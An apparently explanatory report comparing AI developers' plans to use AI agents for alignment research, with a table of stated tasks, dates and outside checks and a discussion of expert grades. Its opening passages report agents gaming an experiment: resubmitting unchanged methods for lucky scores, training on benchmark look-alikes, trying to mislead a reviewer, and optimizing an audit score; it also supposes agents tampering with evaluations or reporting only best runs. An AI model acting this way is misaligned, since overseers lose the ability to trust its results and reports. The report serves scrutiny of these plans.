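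The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated the benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan (some runs fell into more than one category). Misleading a reviewer is worrying in an automated alignment researcher, even at a rate of about one run in 200. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Claude tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but Anthropic warns that future models might not.

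Another test came closer to the role Anthropic has in mind for Claude. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap within about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

This is impressive, but the two models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's capabilities index. At the index's recent rate of growth, that is less than two months of progress. The test was also easier to do well on than the main experiment, where the researchers used Petri, the automated audit that Gram builds on, only as a final check and not to choose the methods. In this test, Sonnet 5 worked to raise the Petri score itself, so a high score is weaker evidence that the model would behave well elsewhere.

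### Why success on benchmarks may not carry over

The researchers now describe their findings more carefully. They first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. They also wrote at first that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, determined whether a fix worked. They now refer instead to benchmarks and evaluations specified in advance, which is more accurate because fallible people chose the benchmarks and an AI judge scored some of the answers.

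Chen and colleagues see three ways automated alignment could go wrong outside these conditions. The most basic is that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too rare in weaker models for anyone to study. An agent has no score to improve until someone notices the failure and works out how to measure it.

Feedback could also be much slower. The agents were able to try so many methods because each took half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days. If each method took a week to test, five agents would need 30 weeks to test 150 methods. Capabilities research often gets its feedback faster, so alignment could fall behind capabilities even if it improves steadily.

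An agent that tried harder to raise its score might tamper with the evaluation or report only its best runs. The agents in this experiment were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Targets, forecasts and commitments

Developers make three kinds of statement about the future that are easy to confuse. A target is something the developer is trying to achieve, such as OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI misses that date, it has not broken a promise. A forecast is what the developer thinks will happen, such as Anthropic's view of what AI could do in 2027. A commitment is a promise to do something the developer controls, such as publishing a measurement or reserving computing power.

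Reporters do not always separate targets from predictions. The Information called OpenAI's dates a "very specific prediction", while OpenAI writes that it aims to build the system. A company can meet its own target by spending more or lowering its standards, so a target is better evidence of what the company wants than of when the technology will be ready.

Commitments are the easiest part of a plan to hold a company to. In May 2026, Anthropic committed to publishing more about how AI was speeding up its work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic published its index in September, so it has kept that promise at least once. OpenAI has also said it will keep reporting its progress towards recursive self-improvement even if no law requires it to.

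Promises to stop are weaker. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a dangerous level. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, so they could keep their promise without ever pausing.

### The plans side by side

The table applies the five questions from the start to each developer's use of AI for alignment. "Stated" means that the developer gives an answer specific enough for an outsider to check. "Partly" means that the answer is vague, covers research or safety in general, or only describes current practice. "Not found" means that no answer turned up in the developer's research posts, essays and safety frameworks, though there may be one elsewhere. For example, the marks do not cover Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap.

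| Developer | Tasks | Autonomy | Date | Resources | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stated: find training methods for measurable failures | Partly: agents choose methods, people choose measures; later role open | Not found (forecast for general tasks only) | Partly: 6% of research computing went to safety in one week | Stated: embedded evaluators to verify safety practices |
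| OpenAI | Partly: AI research, including alignment | Partly: "under human supervision" | Stated: March 2028 (target) | Partly: reports growth in safety staff time | Stated: four named groups to assess alignment and monitoring |
| Google DeepMind | Stated: help people judge outputs, compare and audit models | Partly: AI mainly assists human judges | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Meta | Partly: monitor models and traffic | Not found | Not found | Partly: "enough" staff and computing, no amount | Partly: outside experts "where appropriate" |
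| xAI | Partly: filter conversations; "scalable model oversight" | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Microsoft | Not found | Partly: prefers control to autonomy | Not found | Not found | Partly: third parties test models or review tests |
| Amazon | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Z.ai | Partly: screen requests and monitor work | Not found | Not found | Partly: at least ten safety staff | Partly: security partners tested one model early |
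| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

OpenAI's plan is the most specific overall. It is the only one with at least a partial answer to every question, and the only one with a date. But the date is for a system that does AI research in general, and OpenAI has not explained which alignment tasks the system should be able to do by then. Google DeepMind has described its methods in enough detail for other researchers to find their weaknesses, but it treats automated research as a secondary aim and sets no deadline for it.

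No plan is specific enough about resources. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI cover what the companies have already spent on safety, not what they will spend.

A "not found" entry is not always a fault. Amazon, for example, may have no plan to use AI for alignment research, and therefore no date to publish. Meta's row also omits the case for co-improvement, because two of its researchers made it and the company has not adopted it. But if a developer relies on AI to make its models safe and has not said how, outsiders cannot prepare for it or object.

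Even the outside checks marked "stated" have limits. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations about as much access as its internal risk teams have. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an early idea of how such a check can work. Anthropic made some redactions, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose any redactions.

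That is a fair concern, and under the disclosure rule readers at least learn what is missing. But much of the evidence about an automated alignment researcher would also show how to build an automated capabilities researcher, so the same reason for secrecy would apply. Readers would then have to trust the evaluator's verdict without seeing the reasons for it.

Common measurements would make the plans easier to compare. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. They also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether oversight keeps pace with it. Neither Anthropic's index nor OpenAI's count of agent-workdays shows this. The two also can't be compared with each other, because Anthropic measures the share of work that AI leads and OpenAI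 measures running time.

### How outside experts grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is a broader assessment. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They worked from public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

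Anthropic came first overall with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The existential safety category covers a company's strategy, internal monitoring and control, technical research and support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a D+ in this category, Google DeepMind received a D, and the other six companies failed. OpenAI announced its March 2028 target months before the June deadline for evidence, but the target did not put it ahead of Anthropic. The reviewers doubted methods that rely on reading a model's reasoning or internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". The same objection applies to AI auditors, which can find a problem without anyone knowing how to fix it.

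The grades are a poor guide to AI-assisted alignment in particular, since none of the indicators measures it directly. They also predate Anthropic's August experiment, its automation index and OpenAI's claim to have built a research intern. Microsoft and Amazon were not graded.

The averages also hide disagreement, because the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. A D+ could be the average of seven D+ grades or of three Bs and four Fs, so it could reflect a shared view that a strategy is poor or a deep dispute about whether it could work. Openness also affects the grades, since one indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The index is therefore more useful for judging what companies have shown than how safe they are.

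### Is a specific plan a better plan?

The main argument for dates is that people can check them. Because OpenAI had said it would have a research intern by September 2026, it had to say that month whether it had succeeded. It published what Fortune called an "unusually granular picture" of its progress, and outsiders could compare the figures with the definition and find the gaps. Dates also help other people plan. If an evaluator needs a year to build good tests for an automated researcher, it knows to start by March 2027.

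But neither of OpenAI's targets has a clear test for whether it has been met, which makes the dates much less useful. A company that published a demanding test and no date would be easier to hold to account in one respect, because there would be no dispute about what counted as success.

The more serious objection is that a deadline can commit a company to building something dangerous. OpenAI has a date for a system that could speed up all of its research, but none for solving alignment. If the system worked in January 2028 but the safety team needed six more months to check it, OpenAI would have to miss a public target or cut the checks short. Competitors that had planned around the same date would add to the pressure. OpenAI has promised to slow down or stop if it has to, but it would decide for itself whether it had to.

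This danger remains even when a company publishes no dates. Anthropic has published no deadline for an automated researcher, yet the share of its research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. Companies can have internal targets that create the same pressure without outsiders knowing. If OpenAI is going to aim for March 2028 anyway, it is better for the public to know.

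A plan can also be specific without naming a date. IFP, an American think tank, proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, and setting thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff from that research to either spreading the benefits of existing AI or making further automation safer. This gives the company no reason to hurry, since it gains nothing by reaching the threshold sooner. The proposal requires a threshold that someone can measure, and developers have found that difficult so far.

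Anthropic's condition for letting Claude align its successors is that Claude should first be better than the best human researchers. This could become a rule of this kind if Anthropic attached a test to it. For example, Anthropic could promise that Claude will lead no more than half of the company's AI research until human reviewers have caught nine in ten of the errors that outside evaluators plant in the agents' alignment reports. Outsiders would know when to ask for the results, because Anthropic already publishes the share of its research that Claude leads.
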